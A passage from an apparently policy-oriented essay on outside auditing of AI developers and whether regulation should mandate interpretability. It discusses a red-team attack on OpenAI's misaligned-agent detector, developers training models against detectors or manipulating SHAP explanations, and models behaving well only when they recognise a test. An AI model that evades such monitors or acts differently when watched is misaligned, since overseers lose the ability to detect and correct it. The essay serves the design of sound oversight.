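Critics say the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it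 or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR had asked for more access. Its October proposal, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), would ideally give evaluators the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. More access also creates more work. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An auditor with access to every activation would have the same problem on a larger scale.

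Outside researchers have already tested one system that uses interpretability. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents, whose first layer consists of activation probes. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, but in its announcement METR didn't attribute any of them to the probes. Developers can therefore learn more from the exercise about the whole system than about the probes.

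Auditors who have access may still lack independence. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. Goodfire has a similar problem. OpenAI considered buying it, and according to ITHome, it was the first start-up in which Anthropic invested directly. People who understand model internals are scarce, and many work for developers or sell to them, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule could leave few qualified auditors.

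Employees may also be reluctant to help outside auditors. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell an auditor where to look.

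### The case against requiring interpretability

Suppose that in 2024 a regulator had required every leading developer to analyse its models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind made basic SAE research a lower priority within about a year, but the rule would still have required the analysis. Companies would have had to assign scarce specialists to it, and the regulator could not have changed the rule without admitting a mistake.

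A mandatory method can also give people false reassurance. Sengupta and colleagues support using interpretability in audits, certification and insurance, but they warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account of a model fails under scrutiny. Their example is SHAP, which estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. Developers can manipulate it so that a decision based on a sensitive attribute, such as race, appears to depend on something harmless.

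This can happen without anyone cheating. Sengupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that several explanations of the same behaviour may be equally valid. A company that has to submit one will naturally prefer the one that sounds safest. Natural language autoencoders make the problem worse because they produce fluent text, which an official without specialist training could easily find more convincing than a table of probe scores, even if the table is more reliable.

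Sengupta and colleagues would go further and have developers build models from readable components, with permanent records linking each decision to the components that produced it. They accept that such constraints reduce what a model can do. Given how much extra compute OpenAI's sparse models needed, a rule like this would effectively ban frontier models unless somebody found a design that needed far less compute.

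Requiring a test also gives developers a reason to train their models against the detector. The short essay *Closed-Source Evaluations* proposes that trusted evaluators own the interpretability tools and keep them secret. They would tell a developer that its model had failed, but not why.

Secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer can learn something from failing. If a detector misses 10% of bad models and a developer submits ten different bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is

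1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

assuming that the results are independent. The evaluator would have to limit the number of attempts or ask for stronger evidence after each failure. Secrecy would also deprive developers of the most useful thing that interpretability has given them so far, which is help in finding and correcting the cause of a fault. And as one commenter noted, evaluators are too weak to announce that a frontier model has failed unless regulators with real power support them.

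### Rules that don't prescribe a method

These objections apply mostly to laws that name a technique. A regulator could instead require an outcome, such as that a model's good behaviour must not depend on recognising that it is being tested. Developers could use steering, probes, more realistic tests or something not yet invented to meet that requirement. This is Hubinger's idea again, and it faces the same difficulty, since nobody has a reliable test for the general case.

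Narrower outcomes are easier to check. A regulator could require a developer to explain a serious incident within a set time, or to show that its monitors catch misbehaviour staged by outsiders. The exercise by METR and Redwood shows that outsiders can already run this kind of test. A developer might meet either requirement without reading any activations, in which case it would be hard to justify forcing it to read them.

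A weaker rule would only require developers to disclose which methods they used before a release. Amodei has suggested this for interpretability, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Disclosure places little burden on developers and doesn't fix a technique in law. However, the memo expresses doubt that it would be enough to rank companies, and a company could list five tools that had no influence on any decision. Disclosures would be more useful if they included what each tool failed to show and what result would have delayed the launch. Anthropic's system cards already include some of what its tools failed to show, but its roadmap goal never specified what result would delay a launch.

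Blind tests on models with planted faults would produce better evidence. An auditor could give a developer's team ten models, decide by coin flips which of them contain a fault, and ask the team to say which are faulty. A team that merely guessed would get at least nine right with a probability of

(10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

so a score of nine would be fairly good evidence that the team's methods work on that kind of fault. The sound models have to be there, because otherwise a team could succeed by calling everything faulty.

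Hubinger's objection to auditing games still applies, since a team can do well at finding planted faults without understanding its next product. A recently planted fault may also be easier to find than one that developed over a long training run. Making ten altered versions of a frontier model would be expensive, so an auditor would probably use smaller models, and the tools may work better on those.

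Without access to their training data, developers using today's tools would probably fail a demanding version of this test. In Anthropic's auditing benchmark, AI agents without that access usually missed the root cause, even with the best tool. Passing an easier version would mean little, so for now it would make more sense to publish the scores than to require a particular one. This would show whether the tools are improving and give the slower companies some reason to catch up.

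Anthropic already tests its alignment assessments on models it has deliberately made misaligned. For this to be an outside test, an auditor would have to choose the fault, keep it secret from the people looking for it, and have the right to publish the score.
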